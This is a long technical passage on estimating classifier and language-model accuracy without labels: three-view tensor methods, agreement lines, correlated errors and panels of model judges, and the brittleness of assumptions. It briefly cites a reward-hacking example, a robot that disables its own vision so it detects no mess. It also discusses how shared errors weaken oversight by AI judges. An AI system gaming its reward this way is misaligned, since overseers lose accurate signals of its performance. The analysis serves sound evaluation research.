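Write each row as a two-by-two matrix, P for all cases and Q for the second row. The independence assumption implies that P = M₁DM₂′ and Q = M₁DCM₂′, where D is a diagonal matrix of the class shares and C is a diagonal matrix of how often the third classifier predicts A in each class. Multiplying Q by the inverse of P cancels D and M₂:

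QP⁻¹ = M₁CM₁⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are therefore the entries of C, and its eigenvectors are proportional to the columns of M₁. For the numbers in the table, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3, so the third classifier predicts A for 70% of one class and 30% of the other. The eigenvectors are proportional to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are the columns of the first classifier's confusion matrix. The same calculation works with k classes and continuous scores, and doesn't require the full distribution of the scores.

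The calculation does not show which column belongs to which class. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model that learns to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, after which everyone swaps the meanings of the two symbols. Every prediction is now wrong, but the unlabeled images are the same. Their algorithm therefore returns the lowest risk over all possible ways to match columns to classes, which they call the optimistic risk. A matching algorithm finds it in time proportional to k³.

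The optimistic risk equals the true risk if the model is aligned with the correct classes, meaning that within each true class its average loss is lowest for the correct label. Otherwise, the optimistic risk can be far too low. For example, a two-class model that is wrong 90% of the time would get an estimated error rate of 10%. The alignment condition is weak for a model that works moderately well, but a safety check may have to assess models that have failed badly.

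### How many examples the method needs

Steinhardt and Liang prove that their algorithm estimates the matrices and class shares to within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to the order of the classes, from

m = poly(k, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) · log(2/δ)/ε²

unlabeled examples. Here poly means a polynomial whose exact form they do not state, although they report that the number of examples grows roughly with the cube of k in practice. The factor 1/ε² is the usual cost of estimating an average. The share of the rarest class is π_min, and it matters because a researcher has to collect many examples to see enough of a rare class. The term τ grows with the size and spread of the scores.

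The remaining factor, λ, measures how well the views distinguish the classes. It is the smallest singular value among the three conditional risk matrices. A singular value near zero means that two different mixtures of classes produce almost the same average scores. For a two-way classifier with accuracy p on both classes, the singular values are 1 and |2p − 1|. The weakest classifier in the example is 70% accurate, so λ is 0.4.

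If all three classifiers were 55% accurate, λ would be 0.1, and each pair would agree 50.5% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the standard error of that rate is 0.5 percentage points, as large as its distance from 50%, so the researcher could hardly distinguish these classifiers from coin tosses. Halving λ would cut that distance to a quarter, and measuring it with the same relative precision would take 16 times as many examples. If the views carry no information about the label, λ is zero and no amount of data is enough.

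The bound does not depend on the number of parameters in the model or on how different the new data are from the training data. The theorem holds even if the model is misspecified, and regardless of how the designer produced it. Steinhardt and Liang present this as a contract in which the estimate is close to the true error if the three-view assumption holds on the new distribution. Amodei and colleagues point out that estimating the error can remain feasible even when accurate prediction is hopeless, because the method then only has to report a high risk.

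The approach also extends to sequences of labels, as long as each label depends on the earlier ones only through the one before it. It can handle subclasses too. People write the digit 4 in several ways, so one part of an image can carry information about another even when we know the digit is a 4. The method still works if the views are independent given both the digit and its style, but the scores must then be rich enough to distinguish the styles.

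Designers can also use the estimated risk to train a model without new labels. They need a seed model that is aligned with the correct classes, and they could train this seed model on a small labeled dataset or on data from a related source. Training takes roughly d times as many unlabeled examples as estimating the risk of a fixed model, where d is the number of parameters.

### The experiments on handwritten digits

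Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after modifying the images so that the three-view assumption would hold. To make each image, they picked a digit, chose three pictures of it at random, and took every third pixel from each picture. The three sets of pixels are therefore independent given the digit.

To create a distribution shift, they changed the brightness of each pixel by an amount that depends on its distance from the centre of the image. They trained a classifier on 10,000 undistorted images and estimated its risk on 10,000 unlabeled images at each of several levels of distortion. They compared their estimates with two simpler ones. The first was the error on held-out training data, which would be correct if the distribution had not changed. The second was the average uncertainty of the model's predictions, which would be correct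 if its predicted probabilities were accurate. The new method estimated the risk accurately as the distortion increased, and refining the tensor decomposition with a second optimization step made the estimates slightly better.

They also trained new models on the unlabeled distorted images. When the distortion was small, the new models did worse than the original classifier, probably because of sampling error. As the distortion increased, the new models became much more robust than the original and performed about as well as a model trained with labels on the distorted images. With a seed model trained on only 300 labeled images, the results were generally good but varied more, and the tensor decomposition sometimes gave a poor starting point.

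The experiments show that the algorithm can work with a realistic amount of data and a large shift when its retained assumption is true. They don't show how often the assumption is true. In an ordinary photograph of a digit, a single pen stroke crosses all three sets of pixels, so if the stroke is thick in one set, it is probably thick in the others.

Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They leave open whether one can still estimate the risk when the views are partly dependent, and how the degree of dependence affects the number of views needed. They also ask whether two independent views are enough for an upper bound on the risk in general, as they are for two classifiers with equal accuracy on both classes.

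### Assumptions about the losses or the shift

Other estimators replace conditional independence with a different assumption, such as that the losses are normally distributed within each class. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2011) found this to be approximately true in many datasets and used it to estimate risk. Suppose a classifier predicts that a patient is sick when a score is positive. If the scores of new patients fit a mixture of two equally large bell curves, centred at 2 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, then 2% of the first group and 16% of the second lie on the wrong side of zero, and the error rate is about 9%. Steinhardt and Liang note that adding up many somewhat dependent views would produce such bell curves, so this approach can tolerate some dependence. However, it requires the curves to have the assumed shape, especially in the tails, where most errors occur.

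An estimator that assumes covariate shift reweights labeled training cases to match the new inputs. At the new clinic, flagged patients get a weight of 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 and unflagged patients a weight of 0.64/0.4 = 1.6. These weights reproduce the estimate of 17%. With many inputs, a few training cases can receive very large weights, and Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of the estimate may be infinite.

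They also consider assumptions such as label shift easier to test than covariate shift. At the clinic, label shift requires the share of flagged patients to lie between 30% and 90%, so a share of 20% would refute it. Covariate shift is compatible with any share. But methods that model how inputs arise from labels tend to be even more fragile when their model is wrong.

A more flexible assumption is sparse joint shift, which *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) uses to identify the inputs responsible for a change in performance. The joint distribution of the label and a few inputs may change, but the distribution of the remaining inputs given the label and those few inputs must stay the same. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on estimating performance still makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from. The paper studies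 cases where the population changes and the data also have quality problems.

### A confidence threshold that carries over

Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses only the model's confidence. They choose a confidence threshold so that, on labeled data from the training distribution, the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong about 10% of these examples, and 10% of them have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of the new examples fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 25%. The method assumes that the two shares remain equal in the new data, not that the model is wrong about every example below the threshold.

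On many image and text datasets, the method's estimates were typically two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. For natural shifts in ImageNet photographs, the average gap between estimated and true accuracy was 0.8 percentage points for the best version of the method. The method did worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subpopulations, such as kinds of animal that belong to a known class but were missing from the training data. On one dataset of living things, the average gap was 4.2 points for familiar subpopulations and 11.4 points for new ones.

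To explain these results, Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model in which one feature always indicates the correct class and another is only correlated with it. With enough data, the threshold gives the correct accuracy no matter how much that correlation changes. But the method can overestimate accuracy if the cases farthest from the boundary between the classes become rarer.

### A linear link between agreement and accuracy

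Researchers had noticed that when they apply the probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, to many models' accuracies and plot those on a new dataset against those on an old one, the points often lie close to a straight line. The transformation converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a normal curve. Fitting this line requires labels for the new data, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) observed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the rates of agreement between pairs of neural networks, plotted the same way, often lie on nearly the same line. Researchers can therefore fit the line to the rates of agreement, which need no labels, and use it to estimate each model's new accuracy from its old one.

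CIFAR-10.1, for example, is a newly collected version of a standard set of small photographs. The line fitted to agreement is

Φ⁻¹(new) = 0.857 · Φ⁻¹(old) − 0.205.

For a network that is 95% accurate on the old photographs, this gives an accuracy of 88.6% on the new ones, compared with 87.9% from the line fitted to the true accuracies. Baek and colleagues improve the estimate by also using each network's own rates of agreement on the new data. This version needs at least three networks, which may be copies saved at different stages of a single training run. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with those of the confidence threshold and of a simpler rule that treats the rate of disagreement between two networks as their error rate.

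| New dataset | Agreement line | Confidence threshold | Disagreement as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 0.3 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The method assumes that agreement and accuracy change in the same way between the two datasets. It does not need independent errors, and networks that share some mistakes can still lie on the line. Baek and colleagues have evidence for the assumption about agreement and accuracy from more than 20 benchmarks but no general proof. In their tests on other kinds of model, such as random forests, the two lines did not match.

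The researcher can check part of the assumption without labels by plotting the rates of agreement. On the tissue slides and wildlife images, a straight line fitted both agreement and accuracy poorly, so the plot would have given the researcher reason not to rely on the estimates. Baek and colleagues note that the other methods they tested have no comparable check. A good fit is still indirect evidence, because the researcher can't observe the accuracies. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that scores based on agreement may rise after a shift when the predictions are consistently wrong.

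## What correlated errors do to label-free estimates

The triplet method recovers the accuracies of three classifiers from how often they agree, if their errors are independent. Classifiers that share mistakes agree more often, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

### Three classifiers with shared failures

Suppose three classifiers choose between two equally common labels, and each is 80% accurate. On 10% of items, such as badly blurred photographs, all three are wrong. On the other 90% they err independently, and each is right 8/9 of the time, since 0.9 · 8/9 = 0.8. Any two of them then agree on

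0.1 + 0.9 · [(8/9)² + (1/9)²] = 82.2%

of items. If all their errors were independent, two classifiers with 80% accuracy would agree on only 68%.

The rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is 0.644 for every pair, so the triplet formula gives a² = 0.644 and a = 0.803. The estimated accuracy is (1 + 0.803)/2, or 90.1%.

The error is larger for a majority vote, which is wrong when at least two classifiers are wrong. Independent classifiers with an error rate of 9.9% would produce a wrong majority 2.7% of the time. The true rate is

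0.1 + 0.9 · [3 · (1/9)² · (8/9) + (1/9)³] = 13.1%.

No test using the predictions can reject the false model, even with unlimited data. With two labels, either all three classifiers agree or exactly one pair does, so the pairwise rates determine how often all three agree. They all agree on (3 · 0.822 − 1)/2 = 73.3% of items, and the false model gives the same figure, 0.9014³ + 0.0986³. Each classifier is the odd one out on 8.9% of items under both the truth and the false model. Since the two labels are equally common and each classifier is equally accurate on both, the predictions contain no further information.

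The table shows three situations that produce identical predictions. Accuracy on the remaining items differs slightly between rows, which keeps the pairwise agreement at 82.2%.

| Items on which all three fail together | Accuracy of each classifier | Error rate of majority vote | Error rate when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.1% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 69.8% | 23.6% | 27.5% |

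### What a fourth classifier or a few labels would add

A fourth classifier of the same kind makes the false model testable in principle, because the four would split two against two on 5.3% of items, while the false model predicts 4.7%. But even a researcher who knew that all four were equally accurate would need about 11,000 items for an 80% chance of detecting the misfit.

Even if we rejected independence, we still could not determine the accuracy. Suppose 10% of items are so easy that every classifier gets them right, and accuracy on the rest is still 8/9. Each classifier is now 90% accurate, and a majority vote of three is wrong 3.1% of the time. For any number of classifiers, the predictions look the same as when every classifier failed on those items, because a unanimous answer looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

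The researcher can test whether the errors are independent by labeling 20 items drawn at random from those on which all three classifiers agree. The chance of finding at least one mistake is under 3% if the errors are independent, but 95% if the classifiers share failures on 10% of all items.

### Checks on diagnostic tests

Epidemiologists use the same model to estimate the accuracy of medical tests when no perfect test exists. They often have only three tests, which is too few to check from the results whether the tests' errors are independent. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* therefore defends the independence assumption by arguing that its three typhoid tests have different targets. But two of them detect antibodies, so a patient who produces few antibodies might get a false negative on both.

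In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which shared errors among diseased patients, under 504 combinations of sample size, accuracy and other settings. The standard model typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests (the share of diseased patients they detect) by about 9 percentage points, and in some datasets by 40. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true values only about 18% of the time, and about 5% of the time with 5,000 patients.

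Standard checks detected some misfit in 65% to 74% of the datasets but usually attributed it to the wrong tests. Plots of the unexplained correlations pointed to tests 1 and 2 in 12% of datasets and to tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 65%. Okkaoglu and colleagues explain that the model tends to fit whichever pair agrees most. In one setting where every test was 90% accurate on both groups, tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of patients and all other pairs on 82%. The fitted model reproduced the high agreement almost exactly by overstating the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2. It predicted only 79% agreement for tests 3 and 4, so the misfit appeared in that pair.

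### When a few labels are worth more than many unlabeled examples

*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) works out how much unmodeled dependence worsens label-free estimates. It considers m sources that each vote for one of two labels. A formula combines the votes into a probability for each label, treating all the sources as independent even though d pairs of them are dependent.

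They split the expected log loss of the combined labels into four parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains because the votes do not fully determine the label, and the second is sampling noise in the observed votes. The third, inference bias, arises because the formula treats dependent sources as independent evidence. Labels cannot remove this bias because it comes from the formula itself. The fourth is the error in the estimated accuracies of the sources, which labels greatly reduce.

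With n_L labeled examples, a researcher can measure each accuracy directly. The excess loss is then at most about

m/(2n_L) + B,

where B is the inference bias. With n_U unlabeled examples and the triplet method, the bound is

c₁dε/m + c₄m/n_U + B,

plus some other terms that vanish as the data grow. Here c₁ and c₄ are constants that depend on the quality of the sources. The number ε is the largest gap between a pair's observed E[rᵢrⱼ] and the product aᵢaⱼ that independence implies. In the example of the three classifiers, this gap is 0.644 − 0.36 = 0.284.

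The term c₁dε/m does not shrink with more unlabeled data, so a fixed number of labels can do better than any amount of it. With ten sources and this lasting bias at 0.05, the bounds put that number at about 100, but they are upper bounds and so only a rough guide. The data value ratio, a term from Chen and colleagues, is the number of unlabeled examples that one label can replace. It is constant when the model is correct (below 5 in their simulations) but grows in proportion to the amount of unlabeled data when the model is false.

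They also propose a correction that estimates each source's accuracy from every possible pair of partners and takes the median, instead of using one randomly chosen pair. Suppose ten sources form five dependent pairs. For any one source there are 36 possible pairs of partners, and 24 of them involve no dependence. The other 12 give estimates that are too high or too low, but they are a minority, so with enough data the median is correct. This works only if sources fail in small groups. In the example of the three classifiers, adding more classifiers with the same shared failures would produce many estimates of 90.1%, and so would leave the median at 90.1%.

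*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* includes a test on 50,000 film reviews, in which simple rules voted on whether each review was positive based on its words. The F1-score, which combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of positive reviews found, was 64.81 with 40,000 unlabeled reviews. The median correction raised it to 68.12, and using the true labels of all 40,000 reviews gave 71.79. The correction closed only about half the gap, probably because real sources have many small dependencies. The table shows how much a few labels help.

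| Labeled reviews | F1, labels only | F1, labels combined with 40,000 unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.70 | 67.06 |
| 80 | 67.65 | 68.81 |
| 120 | 68.92 | 69.64 |
| 200 | 69.97 | 70.41 |
| 400 | 70.81 | 71.04 |

Using 40 labels worked about as well as applying the original method to 40,000 unlabeled reviews, and using 120 labels worked better than the corrected method. Combining labeled and unlabeled data worked better than using either alone, except with 40 labels, when the corrected method worked better by itself.

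### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. It is harder to explain in this way why models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong, and why more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

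This measure leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that includes it:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Their full version also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to its answers. For any two of the three classifiers above, κ is (0.822 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.44. With two labels and equally accurate classifiers, this is also the correlation between their errors.

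Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to arise merely because strong models get only hard questions wrong.

Shared mistakes also distort accuracy estimates when one model marks another's answers without an answer key. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if it gets the question wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. Goel and colleagues report a case in which a Qwen judge estimated accuracy at 71% for a small Qwen model and 67% for a larger Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions,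 the two models scored 41% and 51% respectively.

### Panels of model judges

Developers often use several models as judges and trust the majority. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), for example, proposes the majority vote of eleven models as a substitute for true labels in the analysis of texts. Two other studies from 2026 measured how much independent information such panels contain. Both use a formula from survey sampling,

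effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three classifiers in the example amount to 3/(1 + 2 · 0.44), or about 1.6 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. In the main task, each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses to a prompt was better. The last three rows of the table use the same 400 pairs of responses.

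| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Kohli, pairs of responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

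The correlation of 0.44 in the three-classifier example is therefore realistic. Kohli calculated that, on the sentence pairs, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would be about 94% accurate. The actual panel was 72.0% accurate, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Dawid and Skene's method, which relies on independence, was 70.7% accurate on this task, slightly worse than a majority vote. On a related task, it did slightly better than the vote.

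Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, who were divided on many items. Simulated panels of ten people had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so human errors were correlated too, though less strongly. But ambiguity cannot explain all of the correlation, because the judges had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On the pairs of responses, which had definite answers, the best single judge scored 95.5%, compared with 92.7% for the panel.

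The number of effective votes does not predict how accurate a panel is. In the table, the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had the fewest effective votes but the highest accuracy, because its members were individually strong. Treating their agreement as independent confirmation is still risky. Although the models came from three different companies, they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Shared errors also affect comparisons between systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

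Consensus can still work well when wrong answers differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between different models can select correct solutions to reasoning problems better than a model trained to grade each step. It attributes the gain to errors being spread over many wrong answers, so only the right answer gets many votes. Multiple-choice questions have fewer wrong answers to spread errors over. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

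### When agreement and confidence stop tracking accuracy

Estimators that do not assume independence can also fail if a shift makes models fail together. Suppose the first row of the table of shared failures describes the training distribution and the third describes a new one. Each classifier's accuracy falls from 90.1% to 69.8%, but every rate of agreement stays the same, so any method that uses only agreement will detect no change. Treating the disagreement rate as the error rate gives 17.8% in all three rows, which is nearly right in the second row, but only by coincidence.

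Researchers have also recorded failures on real data. The previous section described poor estimates for tissue slides and wildlife photographs, and the accuracy of road accident models in California was almost no guide to their accuracy in Oregon. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Guillory and colleagues in which confidence-based estimates became less reliable under natural shifts.

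*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies models that classify the points of a network, such as products linked by shared buyers. In a simulation, the true accuracy fell as the shift grew. A label-free estimate followed this fall much more closely than the accuracy on the original data, which did not change, but the estimate was too high on two real datasets. The paper suggests that networks are harder because each prediction also uses the features of neighbouring points, so a shift in one place affects predictions elsewhere.

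*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* says that many such failures occur because most estimators use only the outputs of the model under test, which a shift may have biased. It proposes adding evidence from a second model trained on much broader data. This helps only if the second model does not share the first one's mistakes, and the studies of language models suggest that strong models often share mistakes.

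Theoretical error bounds have the same problem. A standard bound for moving a classifier to a new distribution includes a term for how well any single classifier could fit both the old and new labels. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers generally cannot estimate this term without labels from the new distribution.

### Modelling the dependence

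If researchers know which sources share errors, they can include the dependence in the model. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, did this for five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, in 623 patients. Three of the tests use antibodies to detect the bacterium's proteins, so they could plausibly make the same errors. A model that assumed independent errors predicted that about 34 patients would test positive on all five, but 41 did. Adding a shared factor for the three similar tests raised the prediction to 40. The independence model failed the checks, and the new model passed them only narrowly.

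Accounting for correlated errors is harder when nobody knows which sources depend on each other. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that including the correct dependent pairs greatly improved the estimates. They also tried including every pair, with a penalty that pulls unnecessary terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when tests shared errors only among diseased patients, but with more complex dependence the computation often failed to converge. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests it is very difficult to distinguish two common forms of dependence, even though the two can give substantially different estimates of accuracy.

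A single measure of correlation is not enough to choose a model for a panel of judges. Hossain and colleagues show that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

A researcher who cannot model the dependence can report a range for average accuracy. In the three-classifier example, at least one classifier must be wrong whenever they disagree, which happens on 26.7% of items. Their average error rate is therefore at least 26.7/3 = 8.9%, and their average accuracy is at most 91.1%, whatever the dependence. The independence method's estimate of 90.1% is close to this upper limit. Without further assumptions, the lower limit is only 8.9%, because the classifiers might be wrong every time they all agree.

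A useful lower limit on accuracy requires a bound on the shared failures, much like the bound M on a violated moment condition. In this example, each percentage point of items on which all three classifiers fail lowers the accuracy by about one point. If the researcher can justify a bound of 5% on these failures, the accuracy is between 85% and 90%. That bound cannot be estimated from the predictions, so it has to come from knowledge of the classifiers or from labels. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for evaluating medical tests, describes a way to compute upper and lower limits for a new test's accuracy when researchers know the accuracy of the imperfect test they compare it with.

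### Small labeled audits

A random sample of labeled items from the new distribution removes the need for assumptions about dependence. About 250 labels are enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within 5 percentage points. Kim and colleagues recommend using true labels to correct the error estimates separately for each combination of judge and model. Hossain and colleagues use a small trusted set to estimate how judges' errors are correlated and to choose a voting rule. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, with 100 labeled examples each, this procedure chose the plain majority vote every time, so they present it as a safeguard against unsuitable rules.

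Model judges can reduce the number of true labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no correction method can cut that number by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

An audit can reveal common shared failures with few labels, but showing that they are rare takes far more. In the three-classifier example, 20 labels were probably enough to refute the claim that unanimous answers are wrong only 0.13% of the time. To confirm that claim with 95% confidence, the researcher would have to check about 2,300 unanimous answers and find no errors.

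## Whether assuming less makes a method more brittle

A partially specified model holds whenever a full model built on it holds, and it can hold when the full model fails. For example, if the noise v in a regression is normal with mean zero at every x, then E[v | x] = 0, but this can also be true when the noise is not normal. Dropping an assumption is safer in that sense, but several methods in the earlier sections assume little and still go badly wrong when one of their assumptions fails slightly.

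These observations are compatible. We can tell by logic which of two nested models is true more often, but brittleness depends on how large the error is when a model is false. The size of that error depends on the estimator, and the same model can support several estimators.

### The mean and the median

Suppose 99 of 100 measurements are 0 and one is 1,000. Their mean is 10 and their median is 0. The mean relies on a weak model, which assumes only that the data come from a distribution with some mean μ, so that E[x − μ] = 0. The median is the best fit under a fully specified model, the Laplace model from the first section. The extreme value therefore moves the weak model's estimate by 10 but doesn't change the full model's estimate.

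The difference comes from how each observation enters the calculation. In the equation for the mean, an observation counts as x − μ, which can be arbitrarily large. In the equation for the median, it counts as +1 or −1, so a value of 1,000 has no more effect than a value of 1. Huber proposed a compromise that counts an observation as x − μ up to a limit k and as ±k beyond it. With k = 1, the estimate in this example is 1/99, or about 0.01. Armstrong notes that the mean and the median are the two extremes of Huber's family, and that the median has the smallest worst-case bias when arbitrary values contaminate normal data.

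The number of assumptions cannot explain why the mean is fragile and the median is stable, because each can be derived from either a full model or a partial one. The mean is also the maximum likelihood estimate under a full model, the normal distribution, and the median also solves a moment condition, because a continuous variable is equally likely to fall on either side of its median. The median's stability is a drawback if the extreme value is genuine, as in the earlier example of hospital bills.

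### The case that partial models are especially brittle

A stronger argument concerns the assumptions that researchers keep in practice. It has five premises, and each of them faces a serious objection.

When a method makes few assumptions, identification depends more on each one. In the tutoring example, only the exclusion restriction separates the effect of tutoring from the effect of motivation, so a direct effect of 0.05 produces an error of 0.5. More assumptions might add a second source of information that reduces this error, but many do not. For example, if the researcher also assumes that all the error terms are normal, maximum likelihood with one instrument gives the same ratio of covariances and therefore the same error. An additional assumption helps only if it supplies evidence about the quantity of interest and does not fail in the same direction as the others.

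Researchers also tend to choose assumptions that make a problem solvable. Conditional independence lets them recover error rates from agreement, and covariate shift lets them reuse old labels, but either assumption may be false. The same criticism applies to full models, since the normal distribution is popular partly because it makes likelihoods easy to compute. Some short lists of assumptions, however, hold by design. An experimenter who assigns a treatment by lottery knows that the assignment is unrelated to motivation, and a survey designer knows each household's chance of selection.

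The third premise is that the data often cannot check the assumptions that remain. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* recommends an index by Lindsay and Liu that is essentially the number of observations needed to detect that a model is false. For a moment model with no surplus conditions, this number is usually infinite. A full model has more testable implications, such as the shape of the noise, but testing them mostly checks the assumptions that the researcher added. For example, confirming that the residuals are normal gives no evidence about whether an instrument affects the outcome directly.

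Solving for the answer can magnify an error in the triplet method, as the sensitivity formula showed for moments with a flat slope. Suppose three classifiers are equally accurate, and one pair shares just enough mistakes to raise the average product of its predictions by 0.01. If the true accuracy is 90%, the method's estimate for each classifier in that pair is 90.3%. If the true accuracy is 55%, the estimate is 57.1%, an error almost seven times as large. But the cause is weak information, which can affect any model. Least squares magnifies errors very little when the inputs vary widely, while a full model with a nearly flat likelihood can magnify them greatly.

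The last premise is that optimization tends to find the cases where an estimate is wrong. Suppose a designer has no labels and wants the more accurate of two panels of classifiers. Classifiers in the first panel are 85% accurate and make independent errors, so the triplet method estimates their accuracy correctly. The second is the panel from the previous section, whose shared failures lead the method to estimate 90% accuracy when the true figure is 80%. The designer picks the second panel, which is worse, and a search over thousands of panels would probably find a more extreme case. Amodei and colleagues give an example from reward design, in which a robot rewarded for an office free of messes disables its own vision so that it finds none. Optimization can exploit errors in a full model or a small labeled test set in the same way. A guarantee still holds after optimization if it covers every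 candidate at once, as the worst-case bound in distributionally robust optimization does as long as the true distribution stays in the ambiguity set.

The premise about testing is the hardest to rebut, because more of a full model's assumptions can be checked against the data. None of the five shows that adding assumptions would reduce the error.

### Latent variables in full models

Full models are also brittle when researchers use them to infer a latent variable, which is a quantity that nobody observes. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt considers a model in which inputs x influence a latent variable z, which in turn influences an outcome y. For example, x might be the price of a drink, z how much a shopper values it, and y whether the shopper buys it. Researchers usually choose the parameters that best predict y from x, then use the fitted model to infer z.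 With plenty of data, this recovers the right distribution of z if the model is well specified, but a misspecified model can predict purchases well and still be wrong about how much shoppers value the drink.

Steinhardt gives the example of a model that leaves out the weather. Suppose shoppers choose a cold drink over a hot one 80% of the time on warm days and 20% of the time on cool days, and half of all days are warm. Overall, they choose cold drinks half the time, so the model represents them as indifferent. It predicts total sales correctly but gets their preferences wrong every day, and in a heatwave it will underestimate demand for cold drinks. If a recorded variable happens to track temperature, the model may instead attribute the preference for cold drinks to that variable. The same problem matters more in designing timber auctions, where the seller has to infer what the timber is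 worth to bidders to predict how they would bid under new rules.

Steinhardt suggests judging a fitted model by its predictions across many hypothetical situations, but says it is less clear how to train a model to predict well across them. One reader of the post objected that a capable learner would consider other kinds of model instead of continuing to fit a straight line to a curve. Considering other models would help with the curve but not with the drinks, unless someone had recorded the temperature. Amodei and colleagues note that even a family containing every possible computer program can be misspecified in practice, because a finite dataset is only enough to learn programs up to a certain length.

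Extra assumptions can also cause failures. This helps explain why generative models, which specify how the inputs arise as well as the labels, are fragile. Amodei and colleagues point to a large body of experiments in which generative classifiers trained partly on unlabeled data performed very poorly. For example, a model might assume that the scans of sick and healthy patients each follow a bell curve, and be fitted to 100 labeled scans and 100,000 unlabeled ones from two hospitals. The unlabeled scans dominate the likelihood, so if the hospitals' scanners differ more than sick and healthy patients do, the best fit puts one bell curve on each hospital, and the classifier learns to recognize hospitals. A model with no assumption about the distribution of scans would not make this mistake.

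### Estimators that allow either of two models to be wrong

Doubly robust estimators are a good test of the puzzle, because they assume less than either of two simpler methods. Suppose a researcher wants the average of an outcome y, but some people did not report it. The researcher knows everyone's characteristics x and assumes that, among people with the same x, those who responded have the same average outcome as those who did not. One simple method fits a regression m̂(x) to the respondents and averages its predictions over everybody. The other estimates each person's probability of responding, π̂(x), and gives each respondent a weight of 1/π̂(x). The standard doubly robust estimator combines them by averaging

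m̂(x) + t(y − m̂(x))/π̂(x),

where t is 1 for respondents and 0 for everyone else. If m and π are the true functions, its bias is

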